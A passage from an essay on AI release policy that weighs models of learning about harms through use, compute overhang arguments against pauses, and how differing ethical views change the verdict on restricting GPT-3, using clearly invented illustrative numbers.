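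Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines what happens if harms appear only through use. Gans's model has two periods, and the more people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

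An example with invented numbers shows how much the assumption matters. If everyone uses an AI system for one period, it brings 1 unit of benefit. It has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 3 units of damage. Using it loses 0.05 units a period on average, so someone who could never learn more about it would reject it. Now suppose that if the system is harmful, universal use in the first period always reveals this, and use by half the population reveals it half the time. For the last column, suppose instead that a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding the harm without anyone using the system.

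| Who uses AI in the first period | Harm appears only in use, and people can stop | Harm appears only in use, and people cannot stop | A laboratory can find the harm, and people cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | **0.30** |
| Half the population | 0.28 | **0.10** | 0.10 |
| Everyone | **0.60** | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The numbers are the total expected benefit over both periods, with the best choice in each column in bold. If people can stop using the system, they should all try it at once. They lose 0.05 units on average in the first period, but then have a 65% chance of gaining a full unit in the second. If they cannot stop, a partial trial is best, and if a laboratory can test the system, they should wait.

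The best way to learn about a harm depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess without real use. OpenAI's surprise at how people misused GPT-3 supports this. But real use is too dangerous a way to find out whether a model helps terrorists make a virus. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory was a way to study that danger without causing a disaster.

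In both models, it matters whether people can reverse a decision. An API is closer to the first column of the table because its owner can switch it off, while released weights are closer to the second. Gans's argument is therefore a good reason to have opened GPT-3's API sooner, but a much weaker reason to publish its weights. The argument also assumes that somebody will notice the harm and act on it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments that find harms while people can still limit the damage.

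Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use could teach people about a technology's dangers, and that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse. They also warn that a company will adopt a technology too soon if it bears only part of the damage. The same applies to a company launching a model, even if Gans is right that society should learn by using it.

### Storing up a larger jump

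Another argument for steady progress is that a delay may lead to a sudden advance later. Suppose governments stop companies from training larger models for four years, but chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods. When the ban ends, companies can use all these improvements at once. If the computing power they can buy doubles every two years, their next models can use four times as much as their last ones. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, because a sudden advance may be more dangerous than a steady one. People would also have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

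The usual reply is that even if AI jumps ahead when the pause ends, it will be no more advanced than it would have been by then without a pause, unless the pause somehow speeds up chips or methods. Safety researchers will meanwhile have had four extra years. The pause may also slow the growth of the overhang, since companies that cannot train larger models have less reason to buy chips. But during those four years, safety researchers would not have had the newer models they needed to study. A pause is most useful if they can do valuable work on the systems they already have.

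Neither the argument nor the reply fits GPT-3 very well. OpenAI restricted access to the model, but it and its competitors kept building others, so little unused potential accumulated. The restriction could, however, create a gap between the models companies had and the ones everyone else was used to. That gap became more serious in 2026, when companies used powerful models internally for months before releasing them. A long series of weaker public models gives schools, courts and employers time to adapt only if each model is still close to the best when the public gets it.

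### Agreeing on the facts

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, agree on everything that happened to GPT-3 and on the consequences. They believe that restricting it delayed superintelligence by one month and reduced the risk of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. They also expect superintelligence to prevent almost all deaths if it goes well. These figures are invented, and the real ones could easily be zero.

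Ana counts future generations equally with people alive now and thinks humanity could last a billion years. She would accept a delay of up to 10,000 years for this reduction in risk, so she thinks one month is well worth it. Ben counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. The reduction in risk saves 80,000 of them on average, but about 5 million people die during the extra month, so he thinks the restriction was a terrible mistake.

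A different forecast might settle their disagreement, but more evidence about GPT-3 would not. If Ben came to think there was only a 1% chance that superintelligence would prevent those deaths, the month's delay would lead to about 50,000 deaths on average, and he would support the restriction too. If both learned that the restriction had slowed safety research so much that it increased the risk of extinction, Ana would join Ben in opposing it.
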